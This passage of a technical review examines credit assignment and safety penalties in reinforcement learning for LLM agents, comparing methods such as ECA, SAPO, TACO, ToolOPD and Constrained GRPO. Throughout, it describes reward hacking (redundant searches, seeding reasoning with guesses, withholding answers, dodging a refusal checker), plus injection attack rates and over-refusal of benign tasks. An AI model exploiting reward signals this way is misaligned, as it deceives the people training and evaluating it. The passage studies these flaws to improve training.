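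For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues use PPO, whose critic removes the need for a group at every state. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, is given the reference answer and scores each search step. It adds 0.1 for correct formatting or subtracts 0.2 for formatting errors, adds 0.3 for useful results, and subtracts 0.1 times the number of searches so far. Accuracy averaged 44.7% on seven question-answering test sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with outcome rewards. The paper reports this 1.5-point gain as a relative improvement of "approximately 3.5%". The outcome-reward model was a public checkpoint from another project, so the gain may not come from the step rewards alone.

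Their Sokoban experiment is more convincing. PPO solved 38.3% of puzzles with outcome rewards, 50.8% with rewards summed into a single value, and 65.6% with a separate reward for each step.

An agent can exploit the judge's scoring rule. Its nth correctly formatted, useful search earns 0.4 − 0.1n, so the first three earn 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that finds the answer on its first search can double its step reward, from 0.3 to 0.6, by running two more searches that return the same useful pages.

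### Fixed rules for each step

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores steps with a program instead of a judge. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each environment. Five detect new evidence (for example, the wanted mug has come into view), five detect progress in carrying out the task (the agent has picked up the mug), and five detect invalid actions. The program fills in the details of each task and applies the checks, so training needs no further calls to the language model.

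TRCA's step reward has two parts. The first, weighted 0.2, gives a reward for every satisfied check and a penalty for every invalid action. The second, weighted 0.8, rewards a check only the first time a rollout satisfies it. An agent that repeatedly picks up a mug and puts it down could therefore keep collecting the first part but not the second. TRCA adds these step rewards to the outcome reward, computes returns, and compares them among similar states, as GiGPO does.

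Failed rollouts keep their step rewards by design, because early in training there is little else to learn from. In a sample from an untrained 1.5B model, 96.5% of rollouts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successful rollout.

With that model, TRCA reached 92.0% on ALFWorld and 78.4% on WebShop, which Zhang and colleagues report as gains of 5.3 and 13.4 points over GiGPO. These gains are probably overstated. The GiGPO scores they use are identical to those in GiGPO's original paper, while their GRPO scores are identical to those in the GraphGPO paper. Against the GiGPO runs in the GraphGPO paper, TRCA would lead by only 1.1 and 4.6 points.

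Rewarding only first-time achievements lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%. This version also removed the penalty for invalid actions, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding repeated achievements helps.

### The rising likelihood of the reference answer

A helpful search should raise the probability the model assigns to the right answer. IGPO, a 2025 method for search agents, rewards each step for this increase. It needs a reference answer and some extra scoring by the model, but no judge or additional rollouts.

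Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* that IGPO computes the likelihood from the whole dialogue, including the agent's own reasoning and queries. An agent can therefore raise its reward by mentioning candidate answers in its reasoning, even if the search found nothing.

Their method, Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA), shows the scoring model only the question and the retrieved documents. If D is the set of documents found so far and y is a reference answer of L tokens, the score is

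Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(y_ℓ | question, D, earlier tokens of y)

The scoring model π is a frozen copy of the current policy. Only new documents can change the score, so rewording a thought doesn't affect it. In the better of two versions, each search gets credit for the total change in Φ from just before that search to the end of the rollout. This means a search that finds an intermediate fact can share the credit when a later search finds the answer.

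In an example from the paper, Φ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after a distracting second one, and stays there after a third. Before scaling, the rewards for the three searches are +1, −3 and 0.

ECA then normalises these credits using the mean and spread of the other half of the group, so that one rare discovery doesn't inflate its own baseline. It withholds positive credit from a search that returns no new documents. It applies the resulting credit, with a weight of 0.1, to the search query and the reasoning before it. The final answer gets only outcome credit.

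| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| RLOO | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| GiGPO | 37.0% | 41.1% |
| ECA | 38.2% | 42.6% |

The table gives average accuracy on seven test sets, with the same training questions and number of rollouts for every method. ECA scored highest with both models, but its 4.8-point lead over GRPO with the 7B model probably overstates its benefit. GRPO and RLOO both give uniform credit and differ mainly in scaling, yet their scores are 2.7 points apart with the 7B model, and their order reverses with the 3B model. ECA leads the best alternative by 1.0 point with the 3B model and 1.5 points with the 7B model.

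Where the credit was placed mattered as much as its source. Giving credit only to the query tokens lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 35.3%, and spreading the first search's credit over the whole rollout lowered it to 36.4%, both worse than GRPO without any step credit. ECA also reduced the share of the 3B model's rollouts that contained a duplicate query, from 42.4% under GRPO to 24.8%.

An agent could still exploit ECA by guessing an answer from memory and searching for it. If the guess is right, pages that mention it may raise the likelihood even if they contain no evidence that it answers the question.

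In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, IGPO averaged 37.2% with a 3B model and 46.7% with a 7B model, below GiGPO's 42.1% and 47.2%. These averages are not comparable with those in the table, although the test sets have the same names. GiGPO's average with the 3B model differs by 5 points between the two papers, entirely because of its scores on one test set, Bamboogle (64.1% and 27.2%).

### Distance to the answer on a graph

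A designer can write down the structure of a multi-step question in advance. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents each training question as a graph of entities, with the answer as one node. For the question "Where was the director of *Inception* born?", the graph links *Inception* to Christopher Nolan and Nolan to London.

An entity that is d links from the answer scores 2^(−d), so London scores 1, Nolan 0.5 and *Inception* 0.25. A step earns the scores of all entities that appear in its search results for the first time. It also earns the score of any previously retrieved entity that the agent's reasoning mentions for the first time.

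Their algorithm is called Step Advantage Policy Optimization, or SAPO (it is unrelated to the SAPO in the section on critics). It normalises the step scores within each rollout, clips them to between −1 and 1, and combines them with the outcome advantage:

Aₜ = Aᴼ + λ |Aᴼ| gₜ

Here gₜ is the normalised step score and λ is 0.5, so each step gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times the outcome credit. A good search in a failed rollout is penalised less than the other steps, but its credit never becomes positive.

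The table shows accuracy on four sets of difficult research questions.

| Model and method | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GRPO | 19.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| 8B, SAPO | 22.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| 30B, GRPO | 33.2% | 14.9% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| 30B, SAPO | 45.7% | 42.8% | 75.0% | 70.9% |

The 8B model's gains are small, and on GAIA the gain is one question out of 103. The 30B model's gains are much larger, especially on BrowseComp, where accuracy nearly tripled. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the larger model benefits more, and a poor GRPO run could account for part of the difference.

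SAPO adds only about 1% to GRPO's training time, but that figure excludes the work of building a graph for every question. The graphs also have to be accurate. When Liu and colleagues deleted 10% of the nodes, the 8B model's score on BrowseComp-ZH fell to 19.4%, slightly below GRPO's.

A step's score is a sum over entities, so a broad search that returns many loosely related names can outscore a precise one. Mentioning a retrieved name in the reasoning also raises the score, whether or not the agent uses the name. Normalising within the rollout limits both effects, because collecting more entities then shifts credit between steps without raising the total much.

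### The answer with and without the tool

Another way to value a tool call is to ask the agent for its answer before and after it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, do this for agents that write code to crop or enlarge an image. At two points in the rollout, they interrupt the model's reasoning and make it give a short answer. With a score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the value of using the tool is

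Δ = score after − score before

This needs a reference answer and two short extra generations, but no judge. When a rollout contains several calls, the second answer comes after the last call, so Δ measures the combined effect of all the calls.

TACO uses Δ in two ways. It normalises Δ within the group and applies it to the whole rollout in a separate loss, with a weight of 0.15, unless Δ is negative. It also uses Δ to decide which parts of the rollout get the ordinary outcome advantage:

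| Answer before | Answer after | Δ | Parts that get the outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +2 | everything |
| right | wrong | −2 | the tool call and the text after it |
| right | right | 0 | the reasoning before the call |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | the reasoning before the call |

An unnecessary call thus gets no credit for a right answer, and a failed attempt at a hard question gets no blame.

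A 7B model trained this way averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best other agent of its kind. Those agents were trained on different data, so the ablations are more informative. On five of the benchmarks, giving every token the outcome advantage lowered the full method's average from 72.0% to 70.0%. The paper gives no test scores for plain GRPO with the same data.

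Feng and colleagues also tested a version that added the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other. It averaged 67.5%. Its training accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below GRPO's. They attribute this to the model writing its answer early in its reasoning, which raised the first score without improving the final answer.

Taking the difference removes that incentive but creates the opposite one. A model that answers correctly at once gets Δ = 0, while one that first guesses wrong and then corrects itself gets +2. The separate loss also covers the reasoning before the call, so it could train the model to withhold answers it could already give. The reported results show no sign of this, and the small weight on Δ makes it less likely.

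### Judging an action once the outcome is known

Hindsight methods ask whether an action looks more likely once the result is known. The idea has an exact basis. For a right-or-wrong reward, Bayes' rule gives

P(action | state, success) / π(action | state) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the data-access example, the policy uses the password half the time, but 64% of successful rollouts include that step (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7). The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 1.29. Multiplying the excess over 1, which is 0.29, by the state's value of 0.7 gives the true advantage of +0.2.

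The probability on the left is hard to estimate in practice. HCAPO, a 2026 method, uses a language model's hindsight reasoning to refine the estimated values of steps, which requires extra scoring but no new rollouts. The model may rate an action as plausible because it fits a story of how the task succeeded, so an agent might score higher by describing its steps persuasively.

HCAPO seems to add little to GiGPO's anchor states. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it outscored GiGPO by 0.3 points on ALFWorld and 3.5 on WebShop with the 1.5B model, and by 0.6 and 1.0 points with the 7B model.

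iStar (2025) obtains step rewards from a different likelihood ratio. It trains a second language model alongside the policy and rewards an action by

β log [π_reward(action | state) / π_old(action | state)]

where π_reward is the second model, π_old is a recent copy of the policy and β is a scaling constant. Training pushes the sum of these rewards to be higher for successful rollouts than for failed ones. It needs no step labels, but it does need rollouts with different outcomes, as well as memory and computation for the second model.

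Only the sum of the step rewards has to match the outcomes, so many ways of dividing it among the steps fit the same pair of rollouts. Whether the decisive step gets the credit depends on what the model learns from many pairs. A phrase that happens to be common in successful rollouts could also receive reward until further training corrects the error.

### Token-level credit from a teacher

A stronger model can provide a signal for every token. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model acts, and the stronger model, called the teacher, then computes its probabilities for each token in the student's rollout. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike ordinary imitation, this teaches the student what to do in situations its own mistakes create.

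Standard distillation weights all actions equally. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOPD*, weight them by their apparent relevance to the outcome:

1. The teacher reads the finished rollout and its outcome, and writes a one-sentence rule that explains the success or failure.
2. For each token of an action, the method compares the teacher's log-probability with and without the rule.
3. In a successful rollout, an action gets more weight if the rule makes its tokens more probable. In a failed one, it gets more weight if the rule makes them less probable.
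4. The student learns from the teacher's rule-informed probabilities, in proportion to these weights, and from ordinary GRPO.

In failed rollout D of the data-access example, the rule might be to check the table's name before writing a query. If the rule makes the wrong query less probable, the student learns mainly from the step with that query.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 0.6B student with a 4B teacher. The ALFWorld ablation shows where the improvement came from:

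| Training | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.8% |
| GRPO with standard distillation | 53.9% |
| GRPO with distillation from the rule-informed teacher | 54.7% |
| ToolOPD | 59.4% |

Having a teacher accounts for 39 of the 45 points, and credit assignment for about 5. The comparison with GRPO is therefore weak evidence about ToolOPD's way of assigning credit. The paper's WebShop results also call for some caution, because the scores listed for the untrained 1.7B student and the trained 4B teacher are identical, which is probably a copying error.

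In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the rollouts fixed but gave the teacher the opposite outcome. The credit changed substantially for 55.2% of steps on ALFWorld and 25.0% on WebShop. They conclude that credit should depend on the outcome. But an action's true advantage doesn't depend on how one rollout ended, so the result may equally show that the weights are noisy.

The method requires a capable teacher, which must write a rule for every rollout and score the actions twice. The student can't earn a reward directly, but it can learn bad behavior from the teacher. For example, if the teacher's rule for a successful rollout is to use the administrator's password, distillation will reinforce that choice.

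### Combining step credit with outcome credit

In the results above, step rewards helped most when outcome-only training had failed or performed poorly, as in Wei and colleagues' two-step task. When outcome-only training already worked reasonably well, step rewards usually added 1 to 5 points. This makes sense if they mainly help by providing a signal while successes are rare, but whether they can do so depends on how the algorithm combines them with the outcome.

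| Method | How the step term enters | Step signal when every rollout fails? |
|---|---|---|
| MT-GRPO | added to the outcome advantage, on a similar scale | yes |
| TRCA | added to the reward before computing returns | yes |
| ECA | added to the credit of search steps, at most ±0.2 | yes |
| SAPO | scales the outcome advantage by 0.5 to 1.5 | no |
| TACO | separate loss with a weight of 0.15 | only if a tool call spoiled a right answer |
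| ToolOPD | separate distillation loss with a weight of 0.005 on search tasks | yes |

ECA and SAPO both prevent the step term from overriding the outcome. With groups of eight and right-or-wrong rewards, the smallest nonzero outcome advantage is 0.35, so ECA's adjustment of at most 0.2 can't make positive credit negative. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the adjustment could reach 1.0, which could give a search in a successful rollout negative credit. ECA still provides a signal when every rollout fails; SAPO doesn't, but its step rewards can't reinforce a failed rollout.

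Experiments with different weights suggest that too much step credit does harm, though not always clearly. For SAPO with the 8B model, the results were:

| λ | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 19.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| 0.3 | 20.8% | 3.5% | 21.0% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| 1.0 | 20.4% | 2.9% | 20.0% | 45.3% |

SAPO scored below GRPO on BrowseComp and GAIA at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.3. An excessive weight could explain the result at λ = 1, but not at λ = 0.3, because the larger weight of 0.5 did better. Much of the variation may be noise, and the advantage of λ = 0.5 may be partly luck.

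ToolOPD's results vary more regularly. On search tasks, the 1.7B student's success fell from 42.9% with a distillation weight of 0.005 to 41.7% with 0.01 and 39.2% with 0.02. Zhao and colleagues suggest that at high weights, imitating the teacher takes priority over learning from the task. Penalties can also be too strong. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with the judge, a penalty of 0.1 per search made training more stable than no penalty, but a penalty of 0.3 lowered accuracy.

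## How should an unsafe intermediate action be penalised?

In the data-access example, more precise credit for task success reinforces the unsafe choice, because the agent succeeds 90% of the time after using the password and only 50% after requesting access. To reverse this, the designer must penalise using the password by more than 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a smaller penalty, a perfect learner would keep using the password because it would still earn more reward on average.

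In this section, each action has a *safety cost* of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A weight λ, called a *multiplier*, converts the cost into a penalty in units of task reward (it is unrelated to the λ of generalized advantage estimation). The designer has to decide both how large the penalty should be and which steps should receive it.

### Where the penalty lands

Suppose λ is 0.6 and we subtract the penalty from the total reward of each unsafe rollout. Rollouts A and B, which used the password and succeeded, now get 0.4. C still gets 1 and D still gets 0, so the group mean is 0.45. Alternatively, the penalty can be a negative reward at step 2, with each step's return compared with the average return from that step. The table shows the results of both methods before division by the standard deviation.

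| Credit | Step 2, A and B | Step 2, C | Step 2, D | Step 3, A and B | Step 3, C | Step 3, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage, with the penalty | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penalty on the whole rollout | −0.05 | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.05 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| Penalty at step 2 | −0.05 | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Both versions now discourage the password by the same amount, but they differ at step 3. Penalising the whole rollout gives the correct queries in A and B negative credit for a violation that had already happened, while penalising step 2 leaves their credit at +0.25.

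If an agent breaks a rule at step 12 of a 64-step task, a penalty on the whole rollout also falls on the 52 later steps, which had no part in the violation. Like any reward from an earlier step, this misplaced penalty cancels out on average but usually adds noise, and it adds more in longer tasks.

A penalty can also be too local. Suppose that in step 1 the agent either lists the sources or searches the files for passwords. It later uses a password 80% of the time if it searched, and never if it listed the sources. Searching raises the chance of success from 50% to 82%, so a learner that penalises only the step where the password is used will reinforce the search. If the penalty of 0.6 counts in the return from every earlier step, the expected return from searching falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 0.34, which is below the 0.5 for listing the sources.

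A penalty applied only to the step that commits the violation might still work eventually, because an agent that stops using passwords has no reason to look for them. It cannot work if an earlier choice makes the violation unavoidable, as when an agent starts a script that later deletes files. Penalising the violation where it occurs and including that penalty in the returns of earlier steps handles both cases. This assumes that the designer knows which step was the violation, and a later section discusses how to check that.

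### When every rollout is unsafe

If all four rollouts use the password, the penalty lowers every reward and the group mean by 0.6, so it has no effect on the advantages. This becomes more likely the more often the agent uses the password. If the agent uses it 90% of the time, every rollout will use it in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight.

A critic avoids the exact cancellation but doesn't help much. If the agent uses the password 90% of the time, the value before step 2 is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32, including the penalty. Using the password then has an advantage of only −0.02, while requesting access has an advantage of +0.18. Most of the learning signal still comes from the rare safe rollouts. If the agent always uses the password, an accurate critic's value estimate already includes the full penalty, so the advantage is zero.

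A batch-wide baseline, as in REINFORCE++, penalises unsafe actions more than a per-group baseline does. Suppose three of the four unsafe rollouts succeed, and the batch also contains another task with four safe rollouts, three of them successful. The batch mean is 0.45, so an unsafe success gets an advantage of −0.05 instead of the +0.25 it would get within its own group. However, the batch-wide baseline lowers the credit of every action in the unsafe task by the same 0.3, including any safe action the agent tries, so it discourages whatever the agent did without indicating what to do instead.

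The learner needs at least one safe rollout to compare with the others, because a penalty cannot reinforce refusals that the agent never samples. Prompts, supervised examples and an explicit way to decline can all supply a safe rollout. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as ordinary tool-calling agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with similar benign ones. Neither model refused any of the harmful tasks. Given a refusal tool and a prompt that allowed a safety check, both refused more than 90% of them without any further training.

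### Letting the multiplier adjust itself

The threshold of 0.4 is known only because the example states the success rates. In real training it differs between tasks and moves as the agent improves. Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed penalty with a limit d on the average cost. The policy maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected task reward and J_C the expected cost. After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the observed cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below d. When the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, d is simply the permitted violation rate, which is easier to choose than a penalty.

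Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine this scheme with GRPO, and found that the obvious way of doing so has a flaw. It forms one reward, S = R − λC, and normalises it within the group. Let Z_R and Z_C be the task reward and the cost after each has been normalised separately. The advantage is then

A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − λ (σ_C/σ_S) Z_C

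where σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the group's standard deviations of R, C and S. The shared divisor depends on λ:

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ Cov(R, C)

Changing the multiplier therefore also changes the weight of the task reward. In the example, adding the penalty lowers the divisor from 0.43 to 0.36, because the penalty falls on successful rollouts and brings the rewards closer together. The next table shows the effect of other values of λ.

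| λ | Divisor σ_S | Weight on normalised task reward | Weight on normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 0.09 | 1.05 |

At a multiplier of 0.6, the penalty increases the weight on task success by 21%. Doubling the multiplier from 5 to 10 slightly reduces the weight on safety and halves the weight on the task. With several constraints, raising the multiplier for one also changes the weights of the others.

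The remedy in Constrained GRPO is to normalise first and combine afterwards:

A = Z_R − λ Z_C

The weights are now 1 and λ for every group. In the example, A and B get −0.02, C gets +1.18 and D gets −1.13. Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights to add up to 1, so raising the safety weight lowers the task weight, but the two are no longer linked in any other way.

Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because the effective penalty for a violation varies between groups. In units of task reward, this penalty is λσ_R/σ_C. It is 0.52 in the example, where half the rollouts are unsafe, and 0.91 in a group of eight where half the rollouts succeed and only one is unsafe. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. An adaptive multiplier can compensate for an average error in the penalty, but a designer who wants a fixed penalty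 can't get it just by setting λ to that value. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does, would remove the coupling and keep the effective penalty at 0.6 in every group. The main experiments don't test this option.

### What the experiments found

Girgis and colleagues first used a 10 × 10 grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava or draining its battery, with a permitted rate of 1% for each violation. Over five training runs, normalising the reward components separately gave more stable learning than normalising their sum. Normalising the sum pushed both violation rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. With fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated contact with lava, but the agent reached the goal less often.

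This probably happened for the same reason as in Wang's experiments with prediction rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation magnified a tiny reward in groups with equal outcomes. On this evidence, the summed version was too cautious rather than unsafe.

With separate normalisation, violations rose towards the permitted 1%. Girgis and colleagues count this as a benefit because the agent uses its allowance to do the task better, but it is a concern when the unsafe action is irreversible. The limit applies to the average, so the agent can also concentrate its violations in the tasks where they increase reward most. Software that blocks the action is a better way to enforce a rule that must never be broken.

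The second experiment trained a 3B vision-language model to plan driving routes. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of scenes. The table gives results on real scenes, except for the last column, which covers harder synthetic ones.

| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall, synthetic scenes |
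|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed reward | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Adjusting the multipliers helped much more than changing the normalisation, at least on real scenes, but neither version of Constrained GRPO reached 99% for collisions or for the drivable area. Including a constraint in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

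The third test, on school mathematics, has little to do with safety. It treats correctness as a constraint and brevity as the reward. Separate normalisation raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% with a 1.5B model, from 75.1% to 80.2% with a 3B model and from 73.1% to 88.7% with a 7B model. The driving and mathematics tables have no error bars, but the effect has the same direction in every comparison.

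All three experiments assign the cost to the whole trajectory. Girgis and colleagues note that their analysis extends to costs for single actions. The algebra does extend to that case, but the experiments don't show how well it works.

### Critics that predict cost

PPO-Lagrangian, in the last row of the driving table, is the standard combination of PPO and multipliers and uses a learned critic. A critic can predict future safety costs as it does future rewards, and the cost advantage of a step is then the cost it incurs plus the change in predicted future cost.

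In the example, the expected cost before step 2 is 0.5. Using the password incurs a cost of 1, with no further cost expected, so its cost advantage is +0.5. Requesting access has a cost advantage of −0.5, and the queries have zero. With λ = 0.6, the combined credit is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 for using the password and +0.1 for requesting access. These values match the true advantages in the first table, and the queries keep their correct credit. An earlier search for passwords would also get negative credit once the critic learned that violations often follow it.

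The driving results give some support to this approach. The planner trained with PPO caused a collision in 1.4% of real scenes, compared with 4.3% for the best version of Constrained GRPO, although it made less progress and left the drivable area more often. In mathematics, PPO was far behind Constrained GRPO with the two smaller models (60.4% and 64.2% correct) and level with it at 7B (89.1%). A critic for costs has the same weaknesses as one for rewards, and it is harder to train when violations are rare. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a violation, a batch of 256 usually contains none.

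### Step-level detection with trajectory-level credit

Training for safe agents often examines individual steps but applies the resulting judgement to the whole rollout. One example is MOSAIC, the method Agarwal and colleagues present in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. The agent writes a plan, optionally a safety check, and then either calls a tool or refuses and stops. A judge model compares every pair among four rollouts of a task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A rollout gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, plus up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for long responses. GRPO turns each rollout's total into one advantage.

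The judge reads every tool call, so it can mark down a trajectory for an unsafe intermediate action even if the final answer looks fine. However, every step in the trajectory still gets the same credit. Suppose the judge puts safety first in the data-access example. C wins all three comparisons and scores 3, D wins two and scores 2, and A and B tie with each other and score 0.5 each. The mean is 1.5. D's wrong query then gets positive credit because the agent had asked for access first, and the correct queries in A and B get negative credit.

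When all four rollouts are unsafe, comparing them in pairs helps because the judge can still rank them, whereas labelling each one separately would give no gradient. But the least harmful rollout gets positive credit even though it is unsafe, which is progress only if training later produces something better.

The effects varied by model. The table shows rates before and after training. Direct injection means that an attacker hides instructions in the prompt.

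| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Successful direct injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% |

Three of the four models refused more benign tasks after training. Phi-4, which had refused far too many, refused fewer but became easier to attack. Some of these changes are within the noise. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B run six times, the refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. Replacing comparisons with separate labels lowered that rate from 87% to 79%, which is within this range. The same change raised the success rate of injections through tool outputs from 33% to 44%, which is more likely to be a real effect.

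*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms in a learned video simulator, using a small network to predict the probability of hitting an obstacle at every control step. The method also pools these predictions, averaging the 16 highest into one cost per trajectory. It normalises this cost separately from the task reward and gives every action the same combined advantage. In the setting it trained on, its rate of successful, collision-free episodes was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative. The averaging can hide brief contacts. If the network predicts a collision with probability 1 at one step and 0 at all others, the cost is 1/16, or about 0.06, well under the permitted average of 0.2.

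None of these experiments keeps the penalty fixed and changes only the steps it falls on. The closest evidence is Wei and colleagues' Sokoban experiment on task rewards, in which PPO solved more puzzles when each reward arrived at its own step than when the rewards arrived as one sum. Safety penalties would probably show a similar difference, especially in long tasks, but a penalty for a rare event may behave differently from a reward that occurs in every rollout.

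### Rules for refusing and asking first

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of a judge. It classifies user requests and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user before a sensitive action such as deleting a directory. In training, the simulated user answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns its reward only if it asks and then follows the answer. If a tool's output contains hidden instructions, the agent has to alert the user and wait for confirmation.

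An unsafe response earns zero here instead of a negative reward. The algorithm normalises returns over the whole batch, so zero is still below average as long as the agent does well on other tasks. This provides a training signal even when the agent complies with a malicious request in every attempt.

The first version of the rule for malicious requests only checked that the response contained no formatted tool call, so the model learned to attempt calls without the required markers. Sha and colleagues then added a classifier that checks whether the text is a refusal.

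On the team's own tests, the results look almost perfect. A 7B model handled 99.9% of malicious requests correctly after training, up from 0.9%, and 97.3% of sensitive ones, up from zero. On public benchmarks the gains were smaller, and ordinary tool use suffered:

| Measure | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests caught, public benchmark (higher is better) | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
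| Attacks through tool outputs (lower is better) | 36.8 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 3.0 |
| Ordinary function calls (higher is better) | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |
| Ordinary function calls, live set (higher is better) | 75.2 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that safety training preserves utility, but that is hard to reconcile with a drop from 95.5 to 67.3 on ordinary calls. The public safety tests count a request for confirmation as a success, so an agent that always asks would score well. Excessive asking may explain part of the drop.

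Training against one threat can also weaken the defence against another. When the 14B model trained only on malicious and sensitive users, its score for attacks through tool outputs worsened from 12.4 to 51.4. These results give little reason to expect a penalty to generalise beyond the violations that occur in training.

### A capped multiplier in a clinical benchmark

In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply Constrained GRPO to a simulated general practitioner. The agent questions a patient, orders examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The safety cost is 1 if that last decision is wrong and 0 otherwise. The multiplier on this cost rises quickly when violations are frequent, so Chen and colleagues cap it at 6 to stop it from dominating training.

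| Qwen2.5-7B | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6% | 21.1% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 83.6% | 28.5% | 48.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 82.1% | 26.1% | 52.2% |

The constraint made little difference to safety. The test set has 201 patients who need a referral, so the gap between 83.6% and 82.1% is three patients. The agent still misses about four out of five of these patients, and it makes more unnecessary referrals than it did before training.

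The cap is one possible reason, because a constraint becomes a fixed penalty once its multiplier reaches the cap. The definition of the cost may matter more, because sending a healthy patient to a specialist incurs the same cost as treating a cancer patient locally. Of the 485 test patients, 284 can safely stay with the general practitioner, so an agent that never referred anyone would be right 59% of the time, compared with 51% for the agent trained with Constrained GRPO. Under this cost, never referring anyone therefore counts as safer than the trained policy. Separate costs for the two errors, each with its own limit, would remove this incentive to avoid referrals.

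The penalty also depends only on the final decision. If the agent missed the referral because it never asked about bleeding, uniform credit assignment spreads the penalty equally over the questions it did ask.

### Overlapping and repeated penalties

One mistake can trigger several detectors. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, faced this problem at Google DeepMind when they trained a model to interview simulated psychiatric patients. A grader checks eight kinds of failure at the end of the conversation, in two groups:

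- The first group covers recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient (a penalty of 3), inventing facts (2), issuing treatment instructions too early (2) and settling on a diagnosis too soon (2).
- The second covers missing a warning sign (2), crossing a professional boundary (2), omitting a critical question (1.5) and underestimating urgency (1.5).

Only the largest penalty in each group counts. For example, an agent that never asks about suicidal thoughts may be penalised for omitting a critical question, missing a warning sign and underestimating the urgency. These penalties add up to 5, more than the maximum of 3 that the agent can earn for good clinical work, but the agent receives only the largest, which is 2.

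The rule adds no penalty for further failures in the same group, so an agent that has already invented a fact loses nothing more by settling on a diagnosis too soon. It also still double-counts some mistakes across groups, since settling too soon often means omitting a critical question, and the two penalties add up to 3.5. A reasonable alternative would be to add the penalties for separate mistakes and take the maximum only among flags caused by the same mistake, but this requires knowing which mistake caused which flag.

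After training, the rate of underestimated urgency in deliberately difficult cases fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, and missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. The reward also included a detailed clinical score, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. The trained model still omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of ordinary simulated interviews. Omissions are hard to penalise at the step level because no step contains the mistake. The most natural step to penalise is the one that ends the interview, since the agent can't ask the question after that.

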